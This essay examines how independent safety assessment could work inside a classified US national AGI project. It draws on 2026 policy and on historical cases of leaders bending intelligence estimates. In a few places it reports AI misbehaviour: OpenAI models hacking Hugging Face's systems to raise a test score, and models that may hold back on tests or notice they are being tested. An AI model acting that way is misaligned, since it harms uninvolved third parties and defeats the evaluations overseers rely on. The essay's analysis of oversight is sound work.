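# Independent safety assessment inside a classified national AGI project

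## What a national AGI project would be, and why it would judge its own models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, from writing software to planning a military campaign. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it. A national AGI project would be a government-run or government-directed attempt to build it, with most of the work classified. People who discuss the idea usually compare it with the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that produced the first atomic bombs.

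The leaders of a national AGI project would repeatedly have to decide whether a model was safe enough to train further, use inside the project or give to soldiers and spies. Each decision would rest on a safety assessment, which is a judgement, based on tests and argument, of what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards suffice. In a classified project, the assessors would probably answer to the same officials as the people building the model, and few other people could notice a mistake. Independent assessment is meant to fix this without giving up secrecy.

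### The case for a project, and the case against

The best-known official call for a national AGI project came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on the security side of relations with China. In its annual report, the Commission recommended that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In June of that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not believe officials would leave a decisive military technology with start-ups that could not protect it from foreign spies. He also argued in favor of such a project.

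A national AGI project could take several forms. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list nationalizing existing developers, starting a separate government effort, and partnering with companies. They add that a partnership meant only to preserve an American lead might become a full national project once the government wanted a military advantage that no rival could counter.

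In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke gave the name "soft nationalization" to the view that government control will grow by steps like these. On this view, the government is unlikely to seize the companies outright. It will use contracts, security requirements and its existing legal powers until it has most of the control that ownership would have brought. Some events in 2026 fit this view. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a summer in which an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. These two episodes don't amount to a national project, but if the soft nationalization view is right, there may never be a founding charter that provides for an independent assessor. The assessor would then have to fit into existing arrangements that were made without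 one in mind.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, call a US national project "very dangerous" and unlikely to achieve its aims. Their main reason is that a government in a race has little time for caution and makes its own problems harder to notice. Racing also alarms other countries, which may join in or sabotage the project. They list seven ways the project could fail, including war, AI systems whose goals diverge from those of their makers, and an authoritarian seizure of power by whoever controls the AI. They concede that one central authority could impose safeguards everywhere at once and that dangerous capabilities would spread less easily to terrorists, so they rate the risk of misuse as low. They rate the risks of losing control of the AI, of war and of a permanent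 bad regime as high. All these ratings are their own judgement and are not based on measurement. Instead of a national project, they favour building the means for an internationally coordinated halt.

The argument has since spread beyond the people who worry about China or extinction. In October 2026 Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, demanded public ownership, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) until 2040 and making all AI research public. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

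One can ask how a project should check its models without settling any of this. Barnett and Scher oppose such a project but think the United States is likely to pursue one. One of their open research questions is how a national project could recognize that its strategy had become too dangerous. Someone inside the project would have to discover this and tell a person with the power to stop it.

### What exists in late 2026

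As of late November 2026, no classified AGI project is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none exists, since the public didn't know of the Manhattan Project until the bombing of Hiroshima. Declared American policy is to buy advanced AI and adapt it. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum describes a directive to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for military and intelligence use.

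The government's main instrument for examining the companies' models is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

1. Several agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks that measure how capable a model is at advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
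3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order expressly rules out reading any of this as a licensing requirement. It is also narrow in scope. A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered just because it could help design a pathogen or deceived its operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too tight, 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and the order relies on existing appropriations.

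Officials finished the framework for these reviews by early August and have kept it confidential. According to CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. Semafor's *View* on the framework argues that its real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, and that a state would want to keep a head start in cyber attack and defence private. That is a fair reason to keep a weapon secret, but wanting to see a capability early does not make a government a good judge of whether the model is safe, and wanting to use the model may bias its judgement.

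The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, is a science program that joins AI to the government's supercomputers and data to speed up research. It is one of two other bodies that are easy to mistake for an AGI project, and it too was compared with the Manhattan Project at its launch. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion and industry another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing power and access to models. Unlike a secret weapons program, the mission operates publicly. Its director spends his time giving demonstrations to congressional committees and asking them for money, and its consortium includes around 70 outside organizations.

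The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, is a task force. The director of national intelligence leads it with senior officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to deliver a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, according to the Hindustan Times in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Counting from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The name overstates what the group is. An executive order of September 29 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, but for now the new term keeps the old legal definition of AI, according to The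 Tribune in *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI*. The Pentagon likewise renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November and left its existing programs unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA in *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

The Force does show where authority over AI is concentrating. Intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. If these agencies came to run a national project, they would run it under their existing secrecy rules.

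### How the government keeps a program secret

American officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much damage its disclosure would do to national security. A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see information up to one of these levels. To see a particular piece of information, the holder must also have a "need to know" it.

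The most sensitive matters have narrower rules. A compartment is a body of secret information that only named people may see, whatever clearance others hold. A special access program applies the same idea to a whole project, with access rules stricter than its classification level requires. It typically has its own list of approved people, secrecy agreements, and guarded rooms and computers. Sometimes the program's existence is also secret.

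The rules keep a spy who gets into one compartment from getting into the rest, which matters for a project whose trained models a rival could copy onto a few drives. But they also mean that even an expert with a top secret clearance can't examine the model until someone with authority over the program adds the expert's name to a list. If that person is the project's director, the assessor needs permission from the head of the project being assessed.

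Partial access can be nearly as bad as no access. An evaluator might be allowed to see a model's test results but not its training records, which are held in another compartment. If the model scores well, the evaluator can't tell whether it is safe or has been trained on the test questions. The evaluator's superiors receive the score in both cases.

### What the outsiders would have caught

Private developers also judge their own models, and the outside evaluators they invite in depend on their goodwill. The difference is that fewer outsiders could find a classified national project's mistakes and say so.

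The recent history of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models for safety, gives a fair idea of how outside scrutiny works. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The press knew about these troubles because former officials were willing to talk. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, which they could do because earlier reports had been public. In the same article, the academic Sayash Kapoor criticised the usual way of testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps without human prompting), because a tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made on the way. In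 September, Hale reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) that federal agencies had been sued amid complaints about how little they had revealed of their model testing.

All of these people would be missing from a special access program. The former official who talked to a reporter would risk prison. Kapoor would never see the test he was criticizing, and nobody could sue over a framework without knowing it existed. Rival companies have good reason to point out the failings of a competitor's model, but they would have no model to examine. That would leave only the project's own staff and, above them, a superior who answers for both the schedule and safety. Even if that superior is honest, the assessment could go wrong, because a favourable finding lets the work continue, an unfavourable one means explaining a delay to the president,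 and no one outside will ever compare the two.

Some of this loss is avoidable. De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published the thresholds at which export controls apply, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. A national project could likewise publish what kinds of finding would stop a model, but not the tests or the results. Outsiders could then debate the standard, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had applied it. To check that, the project needs inside assessors whom its leaders don't control.

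### Independence and its five parts

Officials use the word "independent" loosely, so it needs a definition. An assessor is independent of a project to the extent that the project's leaders do not control five things: the assessor's appointment and removal, its budget, its access, its reporting line, and the text of its reports. In 2026 CAISSI had trouble with all five, even though it is an unclassified body that tests other people's models and so has an easier position than an assessor inside a secret project.

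Appointment and removal come first because they require so little explanation to the person concerned. The Associated Press reported that CAISSI's new director lost the job in April, within days of getting it. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director. The article does not give the reasons, and there may have been good ones. But an assessor who can lose a post that quickly has to consider that risk when drafting an unwelcome finding.

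Assessors' budgets determine how much they can check for themselves. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. An assessor short of money and computing power ends up reading and commenting on the developer's own test results.

CAISI's access to models depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give its parent institute access to their major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover every leading developer. In a national project, the obstacle would be the compartments that restrict access to classified information. Assessors would need the model itself, the training records and the logs of what the model did, because a summary prepared by the builders would let the builders control what the assessors know.

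The reporting line determines who hears a finding first and who can withhold it. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. They may be right, but all five parts are hard to secure together, because the superior who can protect an assessor's budget is often the one with the most reason to dislike the findings. The request was informal, so it would not change the organization chart.

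The fifth part, control of the text, covers who may edit a finding, withhold it or write its summary. When CAISSI stopped publishing, outsiders at least noticed. A secret assessment has only a handful of readers, and most of them will see the summary. If the project's leaders write that summary, the president may read that the model is safe when the assessor wrote that it was probably safe, on thin evidence. This can happen even if the assessor has a secure post, ample money, access to every compartment and a direct reporting line to the top. In 2002, caveats in the American intelligence agencies' classified estimate of Iraq's weapons were dropped from the public version in much the same way.

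## How leaders have defeated secret assessments

Four American cases are documented well enough to show, step by step, how leaders defeat a secret assessment: the estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002, the count of enemy forces in Vietnam in 1967, the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and the dismissal of senior intelligence officials in 2025. None of them involved AI, but the people assessing a national AGI project would work under the same secrecy rules, for superiors with at least as much at stake. Outsiders know about these cases because something went wrong or leaked, so they are poor evidence of how often pressure on assessors fails.

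### Iraq's weapons, 2002

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint written judgement of the American intelligence agencies, and the most authoritative paper they produce. Congress asked for one on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in September 2002, while President George W. Bush was making the case for confronting Iraq. The agencies often take months over an estimate, but they had a few weeks for this one and finished it by October 1. Before it was finished, according to Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, Vice President Dick Cheney had already stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones.

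The main technical dispute was over high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy in large numbers. The CIA believed they were for the rotors of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it for a bomb. A rotor must be strong enough not to fly apart. Experts at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The tubes' dimensions matched those of an artillery rocket that Iraq already had.

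The White House released parts of the secret text in July 2003. In the CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), most agencies took the tubes and some other purchases as compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Energy Department agreed about the program but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy experts' view of the tubes and also called the evidence for a revived program inadequate. "Most agencies" was a count of agencies, not a measure of their expertise. The majority included the NSA, although the question was one of rotor engineering and an NSA official later said the agency had taken no position.

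The claim that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. Part of the CIA spent months warning that he was unreliable, but the warnings never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was searching the intelligence for flaws before presenting it to the United Nations. Some of the officials in between knew of the doubts but not how much the claim depended on Curveball, and others who did know this later denied knowing of the doubts.

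Three days after the secret estimate, the CIA published a shorter version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, from a later Parliament of Australia inquiry, marks the words that were missing from the public version. Many of them expressed doubt or disagreement.

| Secret estimate | Public version |
|---|---|
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
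| "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of the weapons programs | Missing from the key judgements; further on, the information "is yet to be uncovered" |
| The Air Force's intelligence director disagrees that Iraq's drones are mainly for chemical or biological attack | "Most analysts believe" that the drones are probably for biological attack |
| The State Department's bureau sets out its own view of the nuclear program | "Most analysts assess" that Iraq is rebuilding the program |

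Protecting sources can justify leaving out how the agencies learned something, but it is harder to see how it could justify leaving out their uncertainty. The public paper presented the agencies' lack of information as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding things. The CIA published the paper under its own name, so the White House did not need to edit anything. Few members of Congress seem to have read the secret version before they voted to authorize war.

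American search teams found no weapons stockpiles after the invasion and no revived nuclear program. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports, according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). The committee found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, saw no undue pressure, but Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat, objected that analysts had worked under intense pressure because the most senior officials had already announced their conclusions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*.

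A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that it, too, had found no evidence of politicization, which means bending an assessment towards what leaders want to hear. Slate's *The Big Idea* called this finding laughable and cited the commission's own account of the aluminium tubes as evidence against it. Some 200 pages into its report, just after the finding on politicization, the commission described how two CIA analysts had lost their positions for "causing waves" when they questioned Curveball's reliability. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a foreign policy research institute, drew attention to this passage.

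Neither inquiry had examined how the administration used the intelligence. The Senate committee postponed that question, and the order that set up the commission gave it no authority to study it. They could report on whether anyone had pressured an analyst, but an analyst who has heard the vice president announce the answer can be influenced without direct pressure. However, CIA analysts had favoured the centrifuge explanation of the tubes since 2001, well before the public campaign for war, so they were capable of this mistake without political influence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) is more cautious than the later critics. It says the sudden change between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence, which seems about right.

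### Enemy numbers in Vietnam, 1967

In Vietnam, the CIA's analysts had the stronger argument about the size of enemy forces, but the agency still gave way. The American military command in Saigon kept the official count, which mattered politically because the strategy was to wear the enemy down, and a bigger enemy meant less progress. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had stopped trusting the command's reports, and in April 1967 he asked the CIA to send him its own regular assessments. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* describes this as an extraordinary request to make of a civilian agency.

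The dispute was mostly about irregulars, meaning guerrillas, militia and part-time village defence forces. The command put them at 100,000 to 120,000, a guess from 1962 that it had hardly researched since. By January 1967 the CIA's estimators thought 250,000 to 300,000 was more likely. According to a CIA memorandum on the dispute, agency officials broadly agreed that the military's figure was too low but disagreed about how much.

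| Who gave the figure | When | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Adams, a CIA analyst | December 1966 | 600,000 |
| CIA, in a reply to the State Department | May 1967 | about 500,000, perhaps more |
| Military command | May 1967 | 292,000 |
| CIA and military negotiators in Saigon | September 1967 | 249,000, and 85,000 for political cadres; no figure for part-time forces |
| All agencies, in a joint estimate | November 1967 | 188,000 to 208,000; no figure for part-time forces |

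Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, needed one agreed figure for the joint estimate, so in September he sent his special assistant, George Carver, to Saigon to get it. Carver cabled back that the officers there seemed to be under orders to keep the total below 300,000. Robert Komer, a presidential aide who ran the civilian side of the war, told Carver that counting the irregulars would produce a politically unacceptable total of more than 400,000. According to the CIA analyst George Allen, Komer added over dinner that the true figure did not matter, because any large number would leak and cause a public disaster.

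Several officers who defended the command's figure did not believe it. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the count, had privately told Allen that he agreed with the CIA's estimate of 500,000 but could not go above 300,000. Colonel Daniel Graham, who argued the command's case in Saigon, admitted to Allen years later that he had not believed the number either.

After three days Carver gave in and agreed to leave the part-time forces out of the count. Witnesses disagree about whether Helms ordered him to. Helms said in 1992 that he didn't remember such an order, but that he had wanted the question settled and hadn't cared which figures they settled on. He was already in a worse fight with the military over whether bombing North Vietnam was working. An agency head who deals with the same generals every week has to choose which disputes to pursue, and Helms was willing to lose the one over the enemy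 count.

The joint estimate appeared on November 13, with the new numbers in its conclusions and a table. Further in, the agencies conceded that the enemy's whole organization was considerably larger. The previous year's estimate had given 285,000 to 305,000, so a hurried reader would have concluded that the enemy had shrunk by nearly 100,000, although the agencies had also changed what they counted. Eight days later General William Westmoreland, the American commander, told the press that the enemy was certainly losing. At the end of January 1968 the enemy attacked throughout South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, which stunned the administration as much as the public.

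The low count was only one cause of that surprise. Ford mainly blames the optimism that Johnson's advisers had adopted as policy, and CIA headquarters had also played down a December warning from its own Saigon station. Carver kept defending his compromise, arguing that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed that it had never had the larger numbers. Another senior CIA official thought the agency's evidence was too "spongy" to insist on. Ford spent most of his career at the CIA and may be kinder to it than a military historian would be. But Hawkins and Graham were on the other side of the dispute, and their admissions make it hard to believe that the figure of 300,000 was honest.

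### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, armed and trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to begin overthrowing Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. By the usual account, the officers who planned the landing did not consult the CIA's own analysts, whose job included judging whether Cubans would rise up in support. The planners wanted as few people as possible to know, which was reasonable because the invasion depended on surprise. But this meant that President John F. Kennedy was told the plan could work by the men who had drawn it up.

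Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, was responsible for investigating the agency from inside, and he assessed the Cuban operation after it was over. *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (Kirkpatrick, 1961) examined the planning, staffing, intelligence support and chain of command. According to a CIA history, Kirkpatrick later insisted that Allen Dulles, the director, had told him to stay out of national policy decisions. The survey also excluded what he called the purely military phase. There was a respectable reason for these limits, because a separate inquiry for the president had already covered the wider conduct of the operation.

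The survey was still scathing. When the text finally came out, Deseret News reported that Kirkpatrick had faulted the agency for not advising the president to cancel the landing once success had become doubtful. Richard Bissell, who had run the operation, produced a 188-page reply, longer than the survey.

Kirkpatrick's office made 20 copies because it expected some to go to the president's board of intelligence advisers, according to a memorandum filed with the CIA's *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961). The State Department's *January 1962* shows that John McCone, who had replaced Dulles as CIA director, did send the board the survey that month, along with comments from other CIA officials. He also burned most of the copies, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records. Deseret News reported that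 only one survived. CIA officials feared what critics would do with a leaked copy, and the public first read the survey in 1998. The survey came too late to affect the Bay of Pigs invasion, but it could still teach CIA staff what had gone wrong. Destroying the copies made that difficult because so few were left to read.

### The dismissals of 2025

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, produces the joint estimates, including the one on Iraq. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed its acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had more than 25 years of experience.

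The dismissals followed the release of a council memo that found no coordination between Venezuela's government and the gang Tren de Aragua. The Trump administration had claimed such coordination to justify deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law. Gabbard's office said that the two officials had opposed Trump and that she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. It gave no examples, according to a news report carried by WOKV. The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* reported that she also moved the council out of the CIA and into her own office. Lillis's *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US* mentions a wider complaint that Gabbard's campaign against leaks was depriving the agencies of experts they needed.

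In June 2025, American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Trump announced that the sites were destroyed. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency made a preliminary assessment that the bombing had delayed Iran's program by only months. Trump called the assessment "flat out wrong", according to Saudi Gazette's *Pentagon fires intelligence chief after Iran attack assessment* (2025). In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the agency's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Saudi Gazette reported that the Pentagon had offered no official explanation, while The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Fires General Who Told Truth About Bombing Iran* gave the reason as a "loss of confidence". In *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner*, Warner (2025) accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test.

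The administration and its critics both think they are resisting politicization. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, the administration sees its wider changes to military education and personnel as removing ideological dishonesty, while critics think it is suppressing professionals for being objective.

People outside the administration can't determine the motive for the dismissals. Both followed findings that contradicted the president, but a new administration may also want people it trusts in sensitive posts. Nobody can check the charge of opposing Trump without examples, or the stated loss of confidence without details. The dismissals didn't suppress either finding, since the press had already reported both. They would instead affect later analysts with unwelcome findings, who don't know the motive either.

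### Five routes of pressure

The leaders in these cases defeated assessments by denying access, narrowing the question, softening the summary, replacing or bypassing the assessor, or deciding before the finding arrived. The leaders of a classified AGI project would be able to use all five methods.

Denying access is the quietest method because it leaves no finding to suppress. The Bay of Pigs planners had no assessment to overrule, because the analysts had been kept out and had written nothing. In an AGI project, the director could leave an evaluator off the access list for the newest model, and the evaluator might never learn that it existed. The director could justify this by pointing out, correctly, that every additional person with access makes theft more likely.

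A leader can defeat an assessment by narrowing its question, even if the assessor is free to answer that question. Kirkpatrick wrote freely about the CIA but did not address the president's decisions. The Iraq inquiries could report on whether officials had pressed the analysts, but not on whether officials had misused their work. In Vietnam, the negotiators dropped a whole category of people from the count, so the remaining figures could be accurate but still misleading. The project's leaders might ask whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but not whether it deceives the people running it. They might also have assessors test a single copy of the model when they plan to run thousands together.

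Softening an assessment works best when the evidence is uncertain, because nobody has to lie. Sometimes the assessors' own chief does it, as McCone did in February 1963 when he sent back a gloomy draft estimate on Vietnam and told the analysts to consult senior policymakers. The draft had described "very great weaknesses" on the South Vietnamese side. In the final version, two months later, the agencies wrote that communist progress "has been blunted". Safety findings for an advanced model would be at least as uncertain. An evaluator might report that the model behaved well in every test but seemed in some of them to detect that it was being tested. A superior could keep the good behavior in the main report and move the caveat to an annex.

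One incident from 1967 combines softening with bypassing. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, wanted a list of only the positive developments in the war. Carver's office refused to write it, by Allen's account, so Helms had another part of the CIA do it. Helms sent the list with a note protesting that it was not a true picture of the war. Rostow removed the note and gave the list to the president as a "good news" study from the CIA. A refusal by one office is therefore weak protection if leaders can ask another, and a caveat on a separate page can be removed. An AGI project with two evaluation teams would have to make sure its leaders could not pick the friendlier one.

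Replacing assessors is easier to notice than the other methods, and it does a leader some political harm. In 2025 reporters covered the dismissals and senators protested. But inside a special access program, transferring an assessor would look like ordinary staffing.

The easiest way for a leader to defeat an assessment is to decide before it is done. Once Cheney had said what Iraq possessed, and once Trump had said that the Iranian sites were gone, a contrary finding also meant contradicting a leader in public. The same would happen if a president announced when the armed forces would start using a model and then asked for the safety assessment. Leaders have to plan ahead, so a target date is not in itself a sign of bad faith, but a deadline too short for the work suggests that the answer no longer matters much.

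Closing one of these routes does little to close the others. A director of evaluation with a fixed ten-year term would be hard to remove, but the project's leaders could still give that person a narrow question and three weeks to answer it. Pressure also does not always come as an order. The CIA itself published the softened paper on Iraq, and Carver gave up his own analysts' numbers in negotiation. Rules that forbid leaders to alter a finding would not have covered either case.

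### When leaders press hardest

The best-known explanation of why a president would change an unwelcome assessment, rather than ignore it, comes from the political scientist Joshua Rovner. In *Fixing the Facts*, which followed his doctoral thesis, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2007), he argues that leaders manipulate intelligence to strengthen their position against domestic opponents. In SMU's *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?*, he says they are more likely to do so after making strong policy commitments despite substantial domestic opposition.

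Both conditions matter because a leader who has not committed to a policy can change it when the news is bad, and a committed leader without serious opponents can disregard the news. A committed leader who faces serious opponents cannot back down without political damage and cannot ignore the argument. A secret assessment is especially useful to such a leader, since people assume that the agencies know more than they can reveal, and opponents cannot read the evidence.

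Johnson in 1967 fits the theory well. He had sent hundreds of thousands of troops to Vietnam, opposition to the war was rising, and his aides were running a publicity campaign that the low enemy count supported. Bush in 2002 also fits, since he needed votes in Congress. Rovner's cases also include estimates of Soviet power under Presidents Nixon and Ford, according to SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*. In 2025 Trump had committed himself publicly on both Venezuela and Iran, despite vocal opposition. But dismissing officials after a finding is out isn't quite the manipulation the theory describes.

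Rovner's theory explains why leaders bend assessments, but not why they do without them, as Kennedy did in the Bay of Pigs invasion. The operation was meant to stay secret, so he had made no public commitment to it and faced no organized opposition at home. The theory would predict little pressure on the analysts, and in a sense there was none, because nobody consulted them.

For an AGI race, this suggests two dangers at different times. While the project was entirely secret, the president would have little reason to distort its safety findings but could easily neglect them. Evaluators might write frank papers that nobody had to act on, or might lack access to the models that mattered. A few years of frank papers would be poor evidence that the assessors were independent, because no one would yet have needed them to reach a different conclusion.

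The danger would change once a president publicly promised to reach AGI before China, asked Congress for the money and met resistance from people who feared extinction, the concentration of power or the cost. A classified finding that the latest model was safe would be an ideal reply to all of them. Pressure on the assessors should therefore be greatest around funding votes and elections, and after any accident that became public. There should also be pressure on the estimate of how close China is to AGI. If intelligence officials exaggerated China's progress, the project's leaders could present further testing as lost time, even if no one had altered the safety findings.

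An independent assessment would therefore have to get its powers over access, budget and reporting before leaders commit publicly, because afterwards the people able to grant those powers would have the most to lose by doing so.

Rovner's theory has gaps that matter here. It rests on a handful of cases, and hindsight can influence judgments of how firm a commitment is or how substantial the opposition is. It also mainly concerns leaders at the top. When press reports described a dispute between the Defense Intelligence Agency and the military command for the Middle East over intelligence on the Islamic State, Rovner saw no evidence that the administration was involved. Likewise, much of the pressure in Saigon came from officers and officials protecting their own record of success.

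The director of an AGI project would be in a similar position from the first day, having promised results to the president and competing with other agencies for money, chips and staff. Those rivals could use a bad safety finding against the director, just as political opponents would. Pressure from inside the project could therefore begin years before the public knew about it.

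## What must be assessed, when, and with what access

A project's leaders would find it harder to narrow an assessment if a law or charter already stated what the assessors must examine and when, and what the builders must show them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the fullest published set of such rules. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote it as a research fellow, drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and took no position on whether the United States should start a project. Nobody has tried the design, and many of its parts come from nuclear regulators, factories and airlines, which understand their machines far better than AI developers understand theirs.

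### The assessor's job

Assessment starts with a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it. Hastings-Woodhouse complains that many existing tests cover tasks far below the catastrophic level. She wants the project to develop "limit evals", which test for abilities sufficient to cause large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through every step of making and using a biological weapon. These tests would probably be expensive, so the project could begin with simpler ones. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly or the model may have held back.

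Behaviour is what the model does with its abilities when nobody has asked it to do harm. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A capability score would have shown that the models were good at hacking, but not that they would hack an uninvolved company to raise their score.

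Once assessors know what a model can do and how it tends to behave, they can judge whether its safeguards are strong enough. These include training it to refuse some requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its use and limiting the systems it can reach. Assessors test these safeguards by attacking them, and also need to check which ones are switched on in practice. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that heads of state and military leaders could demand unrestricted models on national security grounds.

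Assessors also examine security, because a thief who can run the model elsewhere can remove its safeguards. They ask whether a spy could steal the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, and whether an insider could alter them. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious insider threat, since they can demand permissions that others can't. In a national project, those executives would include the director, so a security office that reports to the director can't assess security alone.

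The last task is to judge the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The builders write it and the assessors look for flaws in it. The builders bear the burden of proof, so it is not enough that nobody has found a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with American nuclear regulation, under which a reactor's designers must show that a large-scale core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Reactor engineers can calculate such a figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable records, and a new model may fail in ways the old one did not.

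She suggests that builders might one day rely on a thorough understanding of how a model works internally, or on mathematical proofs. But she concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Since she also wants the project to stop at any checkpoint where the builders can't make the case, she concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. This is by far the biggest drawback of her design, because a president who had founded the project to win a race might expect the pauses to lose it.

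### When the builders must report

Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical teams to test their models and report the results:

1. at regular intervals, such as every quarter;
2. each time "effective compute" grows by a set factor;
3. whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for methods that get more out of the same chips. In 2025 OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would produce six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

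Each trigger covers a gap in the others. A model could change a great deal between quarterly reports, and a new training technique could add a dangerous ability without much growth in compute. The list helps the teams catch such an ability early only if someone thought to include it and they run the right test. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the rules to specify the tests as well as the abilities. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers of the largest models to report their safety testing but did not specify which tests to run.

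She would also set the level for reporting an ability well below the level for stopping work. This would take more staff time and produce more reports on models that turn out to be harmless, but the board would hear about a dangerous trend before it had to choose between halting the project and ignoring the rules.

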